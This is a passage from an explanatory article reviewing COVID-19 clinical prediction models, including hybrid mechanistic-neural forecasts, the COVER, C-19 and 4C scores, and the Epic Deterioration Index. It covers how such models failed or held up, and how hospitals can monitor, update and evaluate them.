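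These quantities leave out most of what happens to a patient in intensive care, such as kidney failure. The model therefore adds 15 hidden variables with no medical names. A neural network uses their current values, the five named quantities and the treatments to calculate how fast the hidden variables change. A second network converts all 20 variables and the treatments into 27 measurements that hospitals record, including heart rate, ventilator pressures and C-reactive protein (CRP).

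Nobody knows how much virus a new patient has, so a third network uses the patient's record so far to estimate a range of plausible starting values. The model also assumes that the dexamethasone concentration is close to zero on admission, because doctors usually give the drug during the intensive care stay.

During training, a computer calculates how the 20 variables change over small time steps, converts them into predicted measurements and compares these with the real ones. It then adjusts the networks' weights and the 14 coefficients together to reduce the error. To make a forecast, it runs the equations forward from many plausible starting points using the planned doses and averages the results.

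Predicting readings instead of deaths avoids part of the data shortage, because all patients, including those who survive, supply many readings to learn from. But such a model does not estimate a patient's risk of dying.

### The results on Dutch patients

Qian and colleagues tested the model on the Dutch Data Warehouse. They gave it a patient's last 24 hours before the first dose of dexamethasone and asked it to forecast the next 24. For untreated patients, they used the first 24 hours in intensive care as input. They tested on 1,000 of the 2,097 patients, tuned the models on 97, and trained them on between 100 and 1,000 of the rest.

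The table shows the average forecasting error, where lower is better. The measurements have different units, so the researchers must have put them on a common scale. Readers can therefore use the errors to rank the models, but not to tell how far off a CRP forecast would be. The third row gives the lowest error in each column among four purely learned models.

| Model | 100 patients | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
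|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model | 0.633 | 0.605 | 0.529 | 0.511 |
| Same kind of network without the equations | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.650 |
| Best purely learned model | 0.662 | 0.649 | 0.600 | 0.601 |
| Equations with only a learned link to measurements | 0.718 | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.713 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in every column. With 250 patients it did about as well as the best purely learned model did with 500 or 1,000, which would have greatly reduced the number of patients needed in the spring of 2020. The equations on their own did worst and barely improved with more patients, because they have no variables for the rest of the body.

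The hybrid's lead over the best learned model grew from 4% with 100 patients to 15% with 1,000. If the equations mainly made up for a lack of data, the lead should have shrunk as patients were added. Perhaps the equations helped less with 100 patients because that was too few to train the three networks around them.

The result for 100 patients is also very uncertain. The hybrid's error and the plain network's differ by only 0.03, while their standard deviations are 0.51 and 0.65. From 250 patients upward, the standard deviations are between 0.01 and 0.05, and at 500 the hybrid's lead is clear. Such a sudden drop in standard deviation is odd, and values of 0.7 to 1.1 also appear in the paper's forecasts for 6 and 12 hours ahead, even with 1,000 training patients. The researchers may have calculated some of them differently. Either way, the 100-patient result is weak evidence that the hybrid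 is better when data are scarcest. The hybrid's lead also shrank for longer forecasts. At three days, with 1,000 training patients, its error was 0.691 and the best learned model's was 0.711.

### Would it have worked in April 2020?

The paper does not describe splitting the patients by date. They entered intensive care between February 2020 and March 2021, so a training set of 250 and its test set probably both mixed first-wave patients with patients from the autumn, when care had become more stable. A hospital using the model in 2020 would have had to train it on early patients and apply it to later ones.

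Data from early patients would also have contained little information about the effects of dexamethasone. The Dutch hospitals had admitted 607 patients by the first peak. If the usual share met the study's criteria, about 370 of them would have been eligible. Few would have received dexamethasone, since many guidelines advised against steroids until June. Even in the full dataset, 60% of patients never received it and only 12% received it as the later guidelines recommended.

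Some of the medical knowledge was also unavailable early in the pandemic. The equations for how dexamethasone spreads through the body are standard pharmacology, but those for the virus and the immune response come from a model published in 2021. The experiment therefore shows what modellers could achieve with data from a few hundred patients and a year of research.

The researchers also kept only patients who stayed for more than 2 and fewer than 31 days, because very short stays offer too little data. Doctors can't apply that rule on admission, since they don't yet know how long a patient will stay. The rule also excludes people who died within two days and some of the longest and hardest cases.

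### If the equations are wrong

Qian and colleagues state that they assume the equations are correct, but the equations simplify the biology. In the third equation, the adaptive immune response can only rise, although in real patients it fades once the virus has gone. In the first, dexamethasone always suppresses the immune response, and fitting the model to more data could not remove that effect.

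A more serious gap is that only the coronavirus can trigger the immune response in the equations. The model should help with decisions about dexamethasone, which can endanger patients who have a second infection. If a patient caught bacterial pneumonia on day six, the hidden variables might capture the rise in CRP, but the model's estimate of the immune response could not react to the new infection. The researchers recognise that the named quantities may depend on others outside the equations, and leave this for future work.

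The simulations could not show how much such errors matter, because they generated artificial patients from the same equations that the hybrid model was given. That model naturally outperformed models that had to learn the equations from data.

### Good forecasts and drug effects

Even with accurate equations, a model's forecasts about treatment may not all be trustworthy. The error table compares forecasts with what happened after doctors chose treatments, so a model can do well by learning which patients doctors tend to treat. The same treatment patterns made useful drugs look harmful in hospital records.

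Qian and colleagues argue that equations describe causes directly, so the model does not depend on statistical comparisons between treated and untreated patients. That is true of the five named quantities, but the networks for the hidden variables and the measurements also receive the treatments as inputs. If doctors mostly gave dexamethasone to patients whose CRP was about to rise, these networks could learn that the drug raises CRP. The simulated effect of a dose would then combine the pharmacological effect with this false one.

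The paper illustrates the model with three patients. One had never received dexamethasone, and that patient's CRP peaked about 100 hours after admission. A doctor might have started the drug at that point, but the model estimated that immune activity would fall without it. That estimate could have been useful or dangerously wrong, and nobody could check it because the Dutch hospitals did not routinely measure interferons, the proteins that laboratories use to gauge the strength of this immune response.

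*Counterfactual Probabilistic Diffusion with Expert Models* (Mu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) later tested a related approach on simulated patients, whose outcomes with and without treatment are both known. The approach combines equations with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The diffusion model refines random noise step by step into a plausible curve of a patient's future. Repeating this gives a range of futures instead of a single forecast.

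Their method, ODE-Diff, uses the equations in two places. First, a hybrid predictor much like Qian's produces a single best curve, which the diffusion model uses as a starting guide. Then, during refinement, the method adjusts the generated curve so that the gap between it and the patient's observed curve resembles the gap the equations predict between treatment and no treatment. The researchers can make this adjustment stronger or weaker, so the result doesn't have to match the equations exactly.

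The researchers simulated 50 patients over 14 days with the full five-quantity model, then gave ODE-Diff a deliberately incomplete version without the adaptive immune response. Half of the training patients received one dose on day 3. The table gives the errors on the simulated patients, and the last column shows how often the true value fell inside the method's 90% prediction interval.

| Method | Error in predicted curve | Error in treatment effect | True value inside 90% interval |
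|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete equations alone | 0.48 | 0.17 | – |
| Hybrid predictor alone | 0.40 | 0.80 | – |
| Best diffusion model without equations | 0.26 | 0.19 | 75% |
| ODE-Diff | 0.19 | 0.21 | 59% |

ODE-Diff predicted the curves best, but the incomplete equations alone estimated the treatment effect most accurately. The hybrid predictor produced better curves than the equations did, but its treatment-effect error was more than four times as large. A model can therefore forecast well and still misestimate what a drug does. ODE-Diff was also overconfident, as its 90% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

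The test was easier than one in a hospital would be, because the simulation assigned treatment at random. In another simulation, of mask mandates in 121 American cities, ODE-Diff estimated treatment effects with an error of 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the equations alone. In its only test on real data, ODE-Diff estimated the effect of school closures on deaths in American states. The true effect is unknown, so Mu and colleagues compared the estimates with a substitute based on similar states. These tests do not show whether the method would work for drugs in real patients.

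### Influenza patients as stand-ins

Data from a related disease can also be used to train models. In *Seek COVER*, Williams, Markus and colleagues (2022) developed models using data from people with influenza or flu-like symptoms and tested them on people with COVID-19. Their three scores estimate the 30-day risk of hospital admission with pneumonia (COVER-H), pneumonia leading to intensive treatment or death (COVER-I), and death from any cause (COVER-F).

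The training data came from an American insurance database with 2,082,277 suitable visits to a doctor between 2000 and 2018. The team took a random sample of 150,000 patients and gave a lasso regression 31,917 possible predictors, covering every recorded illness and drug. The resulting models used between 205 and 521 of them. Clinicians then grouped the most important predictors into seven conditions: cancer, chronic lung disease, diabetes, heart disease, high blood pressure, high blood fats and kidney disease. The team retrained the models on the full database with only these conditions, age and sex. They multiplied the weights by ten and rounded them to make a score that a doctor could add up by hand.

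For example, a 63-year-old woman with diabetes and heart disease gets 43 points for her sex, 15 for her age, 4 for heart disease and 3 for diabetes. Her total on COVER-H is 65, which converts to a risk of admission with pneumonia of

1 / (1 + e^((93 − 65) / 10)) ≈ 6%

The database included 11,407 deaths, about 160 times as many as the typical COVID-19 dataset, so overfitting was not a concern. Because the researchers needed no COVID-19 patients for training, they could use all 44,507 for testing. These patients came from South Korea, Spain and the United States, and all had fallen ill by late April 2020.

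COVER-F ranked patients well by risk of death, with C statistics of 0.90 in South Korea and Spain, 0.82 at a New York hospital and 0.72 among American veterans. The Spanish and Korean figures partly reflect the patients' wide range of ages, as with the Qcovid models. Calibration varied more. The predicted risks were reasonable in South Korea and Spain, apart from some overestimation among the oldest patients, but often too low in New York, where most patients were already in hospital. Williams and colleagues recommend recalibrating the scores locally before use.

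Most of what carried over from influenza was the effect of age. In held-out American influenza patients, a model with only age and sex had a C statistic of 0.91 for death, slightly better than COVER-F at 0.90. For admission with pneumonia, adding the seven conditions raised the C statistic from 0.82 to 0.84. Doctors already knew that older people were at greater risk, so COVER's main contribution would have been to quantify that risk.

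The approach also depends on choosing a disease similar to the new one. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, young adults died at unusually high rates, and a score trained on ordinary influenza would have rated them low-risk. COVID-19 happened to resemble ordinary influenza in how risk rises with age. Nobody could be sure of that in January 2020, but a few hundred COVID-19 patients with known outcomes would have been enough for a first check, though too few to train a detailed model.

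### A pneumonia index that failed

The C-19 index, a commercial tool that its developers offered to the public in 2020, was also built from records of people without COVID-19. It predicted who would need hospital treatment for pneumonia. In *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network*, Reps, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested its simplest version, a logistic regression that uses age, sex, previous hospital stays and 11 types of chronic or earlier illness.

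The researchers belonged to the same network as the COVER team, and both studies tested their models on largely the same patients for the same outcome. The table gives the C statistics for admission with pneumonia within 30 days.

| COVID-19 patients | Number | COVER-H | C-19 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,985 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Spain | 37,950 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| American veterans | 1,446 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

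The result of 0.36 in Spain is worse than guessing, because patients ranked as safer on the index were more likely to be admitted. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.64.

The difference came mostly from what each model was trained to predict. COVER was trained on patients who had just gone to a doctor about symptoms, to predict which of them would become seriously ill. The C-19 index was trained on people aged 65 or over in American Medicare insurance records on 30 September 2016, whether or not they were ill. It predicted which of them would enter hospital with pneumonia, or a related illness such as bronchitis, in the following three months. The index therefore mixes a person's chance of catching an infection with the chance of doing badly once infected. Only the second matters for a patient who has tested positive for COVID-19.

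Its formula also gave age a negative weight, which it offset by adding weight for age in people with certain chronic illnesses. That could work among older Americans whose insurance records list many illnesses. In the Spanish records, only 2% of admitted patients had a history of heart failure, compared with 37% of admitted influenza patients in a Medicare database. Patients without those illnesses got only the negative weight, so older ones probably received lower predicted risks than younger ones.

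The index also did badly on influenza patients, with C statistics from 0.40 to 0.68 in 12 databases, so the novelty of COVID-19 cannot be the main reason for its failure. Reps and colleagues tested it under different conditions from those it was built for, including a shorter period and younger patients. They also had to translate its illness categories into another coding system, which may have introduced errors. But testing it on people with COVID-19 was fair because the developers, who had not published such a test themselves, had presented the index as a tool for COVID-19 decisions.

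### A score from 260 British hospitals

Before the pandemic, an international research consortium called ISARIC had written a protocol and chosen which patient data to collect in an outbreak of any severe new infection. British hospitals started using the protocol in February 2020. By 20 May, 260 of them had supplied the records of 35,463 adults with COVID-19, 11,426 of whom had died. Knight, Ho and colleagues built the 4C Mortality Score from these records in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19* (2020). Their dataset included about 160 times as many deaths as the median COVID-19 model's dataset.

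The team began with 41 candidate predictors. They chose measurements that were already known to matter in pneumonia and influenza, or that earlier COVID-19 papers had identified. After combining the chronic illnesses into a single count and dropping measurements that were missing too often, they had 21 left. They fitted smooth curves to see how risk changed with each one, which reduced the list to eight, and used the curves to choose cut-offs. A lasso regression then set the weights, which the team rounded to points:

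| Measurement | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 0 under 50, rising to 7 at 80 and over |
| Sex | 1 for men |
| Chronic illnesses | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Breaths per minute | 1 for 20 to 29, 2 for 30 or more |
| Oxygen saturation without extra oxygen | 2 if below 92% |
| Reduced consciousness | 2 |
| Urea in the blood (mmol/L) | 1 for 7 to 14, 3 above 14 |
| C-reactive protein (mg/L) | 1 for 50 to 99, 2 for 100 or more |

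A 72-year-old man with one chronic illness who is alert, breathes 24 times a minute, and has an oxygen saturation of 90%, a urea of 8 and a CRP of 120 scores 14. In the validation data, 31% of patients with 9 to 14 points died, compared with 1% of those with 3 or fewer and 62% of those with 15 or more.

With this much data, a simple score predicted death almost as well as machine learning. The team also trained XGBoost on the same patients with more predictors, and it reached a C statistic of 0.78 on 22,361 validation patients, compared with 0.77 for the score. The small gain suggests that routine measurements on admission contain little information about death that a sum of points misses, so machine learning could hardly have done much better with these data, even with more patients.

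The validation patients joined the study between 21 May and 29 June, when the data closed. But the team left out anyone admitted in the final four weeks, so all of them were in hospital by about 1 June. Many may have been first-wave patients whose records arrived late. The score's perfect calibration in this group is therefore weak evidence that it would stay accurate over time.

*Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* provides better evidence. It followed 76,588 patients in 306 British hospitals from August 2020 to February 2021. The C statistic was 0.78, and the predicted risks remained accurate without recalibration, even though the share of patients who died had fallen from 32% to 17%. The average prediction must therefore have fallen by almost as much. Since the score has no input for treatment or date, second-wave patients must have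 arrived with clearly lower scores. In other countries, the score needed the local adjustment that de Jong and colleagues recommended.

The score came too late for the first British peak. The team stopped collecting training data on 20 May, and the paper appeared in September. Older pneumonia scores may have been the best tools available to doctors in March and April. Knight and colleagues compared 15 existing scores on their validation patients and found that most of those designed for ordinary pneumonia did at least as well as those built for COVID-19 from small groups of patients.

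| Score | Built for | C statistic | Patients with the necessary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-CURB65 | Pneumonia | 0.76 | 1,553 |
| A-DROP | Pneumonia | 0.74 | 15,572 |
| Xie | COVID-19 | 0.73 | 1,753 |
| CURB65 | Pneumonia | 0.72 | 15,560 |
| COVID-GRAM | COVID-19 | 0.71 | 1,239 |
| DL | COVID-19 | 0.67 | 16,345 |

The differences among the top scores are small, and each score covers a different subset of patients. Still, a doctor with CURB65 would have lost no accuracy by ignoring the new COVID-19 scores. Like COVER, CURB65 was developed with data from a related disease, and it was already in use when the first COVID-19 patients arrived.

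### Models trained on ordinary intensive care

Ordinary intensive care records are another large source of data. Researchers can train a network on tens of thousands of past patients (pretraining), then adjust its weights on a smaller group from the hospital or disease of interest (fine-tuning). The network learns general patterns in the first step, such as how oxygen levels behave before a patient needs a ventilator, so the smaller dataset is needed only to correct them.

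Fine-tuning needs patients with known outcomes, which an outbreak lacks at first. Without fine-tuning, a pretrained network may perform worse at a new hospital, even one that treats the same diseases. One model of respiratory failure, trained on intensive care patients in San Diego, had an AUC about 12% lower in another hospital's unit. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Lu and Nemati, 2025) cites that result as a reason to look for a method that needs no outcomes from the new hospital.

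Their method adjusts the network for each patient at the moment of prediction. During training, the network learns both to predict whether a patient will need a ventilator within 24 hours and to fill in measurements that the researchers have hidden. Filling in measurements does not require knowing the patient's outcome, because the hidden values are in the record. For a new patient, the system hides some of the measurements and takes five small training steps to make the network better at filling them in. It then predicts whether the patient will need a ventilator and restores the original weights before the next patient.

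Lu and Nemati added two things to this existing idea. Their system hides mainly the measurements that matter most for predicting ventilation, so that practising on them helps the main task. It also keeps the network's internal summary of each patient close to four typical patterns from the training data, which limits the damage from an unusual or faulty record.

They trained the network on 24,943 intensive care stays from one institution between 2016 and 2023, and tested it on three other groups of patients.

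| Test patients | Stays | Ventilated | C statistic without adaptation | C statistic with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same institution, early 2024 | 1,835 | 104 | 0.840 | 0.850 |
| Second institution | 2,564 | 141 | 0.838 | 0.841 |
| MIMIC-IV, a public database | 2,069 | 244 | 0.753 | 0.772 |

These gains are small. With 104 ventilated patients, the confidence interval around a C statistic of 0.85 extends almost 0.05 in each direction, although comparing models on the same patients is more precise. Adaptation can also make performance worse. Lu and Nemati tested eight earlier methods, and in each of the first two groups, seven of them did worse than the unadapted network. When the researchers kept the adjustments from one patient to the next instead of resetting the weights, performance in two of the groups improved at first, then declined as small errors built up.

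A new disease is harder to handle with this kind of adaptation, which uses only patients' measurements. It can adjust to a change in the mix of patients or in how a hospital records their measurements, but it cannot detect when the same measurements start to mean a different risk, because that requires data on outcomes. Lu and Nemati acknowledge this weakness. In the spring of 2020, the link between measurements and outcomes was changing as doctors revised their views on when to put patients on ventilators. Lu and Nemati's study also could not test the method on an unknown disease, since its training data ran through the pandemic years.

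Pretraining also does not teach a network what a drug does. The transformer in the TWICE tests was pretrained on a very large set of intensive care records and still missed most of dexamethasone's benefit. More records of the same kind would contain the same confounding.

### Small tables and language models

Another type of pretraining is designed for small datasets. TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, was pretrained on millions of artificial datasets. Given a table of a few hundred patients with known outcomes, it can predict outcomes for new patients without further training. It has in effect learned which patterns in small tables tend to be real, which limits overfitting much as a well-chosen penalty does in a regression.

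Training the network on artificial datasets should reduce overfitting, but those datasets contain no information about viruses or lungs. The network still has only 71 deaths from which to learn how COVID-19 kills. If a hospital's table leaves out unfinished stays, or defines severe illness as admission to intensive care, the network will reproduce those errors, just as a regression would.

General language models, by contrast, are trained on medical text. If today's models had existed in January 2020, they could have drawn on what doctors had written about influenza, ordinary pneumonia and SARS, the related coronavirus disease that spread in 2003. They might have suggested sensible predictors, as the clinicians did for COVER, or rough weights for them. How well this worked would have depended, as it did for COVER, on how closely COVID-19 resembled the older diseases.

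Testing this on the records of 2020 is difficult. The training data of any language model trained since then includes thousands of papers about COVID-19, some of which report which patients died and why. The model could score well on first-wave patients by using facts that nobody had at the time. A fair test needs a model trained only on text from before the disease appeared, and its predictions must be recorded before the patients' outcomes are known.

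## When a clinical prediction is reliable enough to act on

A model is reliable for a particular decision, in a particular hospital and period, if acting on its predictions there does more good than acting on what staff already know. A model that is reliable for one decision may not be reliable for another. In New York in the autumn of 2020, for example, NOCOS predicted ventilation accurately but deaths badly for the same patients.

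A model that does well on average can still perform differently from one hospital to another. In Pike's experiments on intensive care records, adding trends to the latest measurements improved the predictions in 91% of the 79 larger test hospitals, but in only 76% of all 204. Small hospitals give noisy results, so some of the exceptions are probably due to chance. Still, a manager who knew only the average could not tell whether the trends would help at their own hospital.

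The period matters too, because the same alert can imply a different risk even when the model ranks patients just as well. In *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, 4.2% of ordinary ward stays included a serious deterioration, compared with 20.6% of COVID-19 stays. Suppose an alert is five times as likely for a patient who will deteriorate as for one who will not, so that it multiplies the odds of deterioration by five. The risk after an alert is then about 18% for an ordinary patient and about 56% for a COVID-19 patient, and the higher risk could justify a very different response.

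### The argument from 2020

Many people draw a general lesson from the early COVID-19 models:

1. The models failed on new patients.
2. They failed because data were scarce and because patients and care were changing.
3. Other clinical AI will meet both problems.
4. Therefore, a good score on past patients does not justify using a model.

Some models did not fail. The 4C Mortality Score kept its accuracy through the second British wave without recalibration. Two warning models trained before the pandemic also ranked COVID-19 patients by risk about as well as they ranked other patients. On 607 COVID-19 stays, PICTURE, which came from the same research team as *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers*, had a C statistic of 0.85, and the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial product, had one of 0.80.

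Most of the models that outside teams tested either ranked patients no better than age or oxygen saturation did, or gave inaccurate risk estimates. Their original scores did not predict which ones would perform well in later tests. The Xie model's C statistic was near-perfect in its own paper but fell substantially in the 18-country test, while the 4C score's was modest at first and did not fall.

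Design mistakes also caused failures, alongside small datasets and changing patients. The Wuhan decision tree was trained on blood samples taken just before death or discharge, and the C-19 index mixed the risk of catching an infection with the risk of becoming seriously ill from it. More patients would not have fixed either mistake, and careful researchers could have avoided both in March 2020. But good methods did not always prevent failure. NOCOS was trained on data that included plenty of deaths and accounted for the date of admission, yet it still predicted far too many deaths in New York's second wave.

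The premise that other clinical AI will have both problems is the weakest, because many current models are trained on far more patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 2.08 million stays in 15 Danish hospitals between 2018 and 2023. Researchers compared NEWS, the bedside warning score, with an XGBoost model that also used laboratory results and medical history to predict death within 24 hours. Overfitting is a minor worry for common outcomes in datasets of this size.

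Even so, the extra information helped little in most patients. Across all stays, the XGBoost model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did. Among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, it identified 78 more per 10,000. A hospital could reasonably use XGBoost for patients who are already unstable and NEWS for everyone else. The study used past records, so it does not show whether the additional warnings would have saved anyone.

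Data remain scarce for rare outcomes, small groups of patients and new diseases, and more old data cannot protect a model from a change in care. Changes in patients or care are therefore a problem for prediction in most of medicine, while scarce data are a problem in only some of it.

The conclusion holds because it follows from much weaker premises. A good score on past patients can be misleading, and the score alone does not show when it is, so further checks are necessary. This does not mean hospitals should do without models, because doctors' judgement is also based on past patients, and a new disease can mislead them too.

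### The Epic Deterioration Index in 2020

The Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) is a warning score built into the records software of Epic Systems, the company behind the sepsis alarm. More than 100 American hospitals had it when the pandemic began, and many used it for COVID-19 patients before anyone outside the company had tested it. The software calculates a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using information already in the record, such as vital signs, blood results, nurses' assessments and age.

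*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) tested the index on 392 COVID-19 stays on ordinary wards at one large academic hospital between March and May 2020. In 103 of those stays, the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index had a C statistic of 0.79. Of the patients, 14% scored 68.8 or higher, and 74% of that group deteriorated, with a median warning of 24 hours.

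That cut-off caught only 39% of the patients who deteriorated, about 40 of the 103. It also flagged about 15 who did not. If doctors would accept two needless moves to a monitored bed for each useful one, the net benefit is

40/392 − 15/392 × 1/2 ≈ 0.08

This is better than moving nobody, so it was reasonable to act on a high score. A low or middling score gave little reassurance, because most of the patients who deteriorated had never reached the threshold. The calculation does not compare the score with what doctors already suspected.

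Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected the outside tests of Epic's models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The table shows some of the results for the EDI.

| Test patients | Number | Share who deteriorated | C statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Michigan, first study | 392 | 26% | 0.79 |
| COVID-19, Michigan, second study | 607 | 21% | 0.80 |
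| COVID-19, study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 500 | 25% | 0.63 |
| Other patients, Michigan | 21,740 | 4% | 0.80 |
| All inpatients, San Diego | 13,750 | 12% | 0.72 |

The two Michigan groups of COVID-19 patients probably have many patients in common, so success in both is weaker evidence than success in two independent groups. Seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven group had C statistics from 0.72 to 0.85, a wide range for a single hospital group.

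The EDI's average across all the tests was 0.79, almost the same as Epic's own figure of 0.80. For the sepsis model, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but outsiders found 0.65. A hospital could not have known from Epic's figures alone that only those for the EDI would hold up. One study in the review compared six warning scores over 362,926 stays and found that NEWS, which needs no AI, outperformed the EDI.

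A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count its predictions. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, analysed more than five million predictions for 13,737 patients, an average of over 360 each. The deterioration index performed acceptably when they scored every prediction separately, but poorly when they scored each hospital stay once. It also performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

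*Development and Validation of the COVID-19 Hospitalized Patient Deterioration Index* described a version adapted to COVID-19, but *The American Journal of Managed Care* did not publish the paper until December 2023.

### Uncertain and unfamiliar patients

Software can show a range with each prediction instead of a single number. In the earlier example of many hospitals training the same ten-parameter regression, a patient with a true risk of 30% could receive a prediction from 15% to 51%. If a decision depended on whether the risk was above one in three, a doctor who saw that range would know that the prediction could not settle it, and could ask a senior colleague instead. A range of 5% to 12%, if accurate, would settle the decision because all of it is below the threshold.

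These ranges reflect how few patients the model learned from, so they give a useful warning about overfitting. They give almost no warning about shift because they don't measure whether new patients resemble the earlier ones. A model trained on 12,163 patients, as NOCOS was, would have given most people narrow ranges, but in the second wave many of those ranges would have missed the true risk because similar patients had become less likely to die.

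A model can also withhold predictions for patients unlike those in its training data. The simplest rule is to give no prediction when a measurement lies outside the training range, or when the training data contain too few similar patients. A rule like this might have flagged many of the patients in Africa and India who received predictions from the Zhang model, because they were much younger than the Chinese patients it was trained on.

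It would have done less in Europe in March 2020. A 70-year-old with a fever and an oxygen saturation of 88% resembled the pneumonia patients that models had been trained on, and the models had no measurement of the new virus. Switching the models off instead for everyone with the new diagnosis would have thrown away useful warnings, because PICTURE and the EDI ranked those patients well.

When a model declines to make a prediction, the hospital also needs a plan for that patient. If the software shows a blank, a busy nurse may read it as low risk. A research team that leaves these patients out of its tests is likely to report a better C statistic than the model would achieve across the whole ward, because unfamiliar patients are often the hardest to predict.

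### Silent running and drift

In silent running, the model makes predictions for real patients without showing them to ward staff, and the hospital then compares the predictions with what happened. This catches missing data feeds, wrong units, local miscalibration and an unmanageable number of alerts, none of which show up in old records. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, did something similar in 2023 before it relied on the EDI. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee at its flagship hospital checked how often alerts went off and for which patients, then adjusted the system because it was too sensitive.

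Running a model silently cannot show how staff will react to its alerts. It also takes time, because checking the average predicted risk can require more than 200 patients, plus four weeks for the last of them to reach day 28.

After that, the hospital has to watch for drift, a change over time in its patients or their outcomes. Suppose it admits 20 COVID-19 patients a day, with an average age of 65 and a standard deviation of 16 years. If new patients are suddenly five years younger on average, the hospital can detect the change within a week. After five days it has admitted 100 of them, and the standard error of their average age is 1.6 years, so the five-year drop is about three times the standard error.

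If the patients stay the same but a new drug lowers their 28-day death rate from 20% to 15%, nothing in the admission records changes. About 200 patients are needed before the 5-point gap is twice its standard error of 2.5 points. The hospital admits them in ten days, but the last of them reaches day 28 on day 38. A hospital with five admissions a day would wait 68 days. Even then, either hospital has only about an even chance of seeing a gap that large, because the observed death rate may by chance be higher than 15%.

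In the second wave, the death rate in New York's hospitals halved among patients who looked much the same as before. Monitoring age and oxygen saturation would not have revealed a problem. Monitoring missing blood tests would have raised an alarm, because doctors had started testing far more patients, but the extra testing was not the main reason for the model's error. The daily number of alerts can also signal a problem quickly, as it did when sepsis alerts surged in 2020, but it does not show whether the alerts are right.

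Hospitals can check a model's predictions sooner by choosing an outcome that they can observe sooner. If a model predicts deterioration over the next day, they can check the prediction a day later. For a model that predicts death within 28 days, they can track deaths in the first week of each stay, although patients who die early may differ from those who die late.

### Updating without learning the wrong lesson

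Hospitals might recalibrate a model on a fixed schedule, such as monthly, or only when monitoring shows a problem. A schedule is less likely to be forgotten, and it also corrects for slow changes that never trigger an alarm. But the hospital has to decide how far back the data should go. One month may include too few patients, while a year may consist mostly of patients treated in ways that are no longer used, as first-wave patients dominated the data for the retrained model near Barcelona.

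Updating a model can also make its predictions worse. A hospital that recalibrated at the end of March 2020 would have built that month's exceptional death rate into its predictions for April. Once staff act on a model, its warnings also change the outcomes used to update it. A hospital can limit this by withholding alerts for a small random share of patients, whose outcomes show what happens without them, but doctors may reasonably object to hiding a warning they trust. Running each new version alongside the old one for a few weeks, without showing staff its predictions, is easier to accept and would reveal many bad updates.

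### Does the alert help patients?

None of these checks shows that patients do better when staff receive the predictions. The RWJBarnabas group and researchers at Rutgers, a university in New Jersey, studied that question in a 2026 paper in *NEJM AI*. The group introduced the EDI at 11 hospitals, with automatic messages to their rapid response teams, the critical care staff who come to a ward when a patient gets worse (Rutgers Health, *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*). According to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, a score above 60 sent a message straight to the team's mobile devices unless the patient was already receiving intensive or comfort care, or had triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

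The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. After the change, their death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and their odds of death, adjusted for differences between patients, were 18% lower. Rapid response teams attended 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The adjusted 18% reduction in the odds of death would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%. That is 3.3 of the 4.5 percentage points by which the observed rate fell, and the rest probably reflects differences between the patients before and after.

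The larger limit is that patients after the change were compared with patients before it, so anything else that improved over the same period could have contributed. Hospital death rates can change a lot without any alert, as New York's did in 2020. The group was also still moving hospitals to Epic's software, which may have changed what staff recorded.

The mix of patients classed as "high-risk" could also have changed. If the programme led nurses to take more measurements, more patients with passing problems might have reached a score of 60. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died. Adding 242 milder patients who all survived would lower the death rate from 23.1% to 18.6% without saving anyone. Adjusting for severity of illness would correct some of this, but only to the extent that severity was recorded.

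The researchers attribute the benefit to a combination of staff training, greater awareness, on-screen alerts and messages to the teams. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the study, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm." If so, a hospital that installs only the software should not expect the same result. The study's design does not support Pennic's claim that it "proved" the alerts reduced deaths, though the result is encouraging and an effect of this size is plausible.

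An earlier study with a stronger design, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), covered 9,938 patients at one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022, where a high EDI score also triggered an alert. It used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups are almost equally ill, but only the patients above the threshold trigger an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes is probably due to the alert. The share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert.

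This estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and two of the three events it counts are decisions by staff. In the New Jersey study, more rapid response visits are part of the treatment, while this study counts a rapid response call as a bad outcome, so the two results are hard to combine. Deaths would be a fairer measure for both.

A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. In one such trial, researchers randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without a different warning score, which is based on how closely nurses watch each patient. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the score. That benefit may depend on local nursing habits, because monitoring patterns are the kind of information that transferred poorly between hospitals in Pike's experiments.

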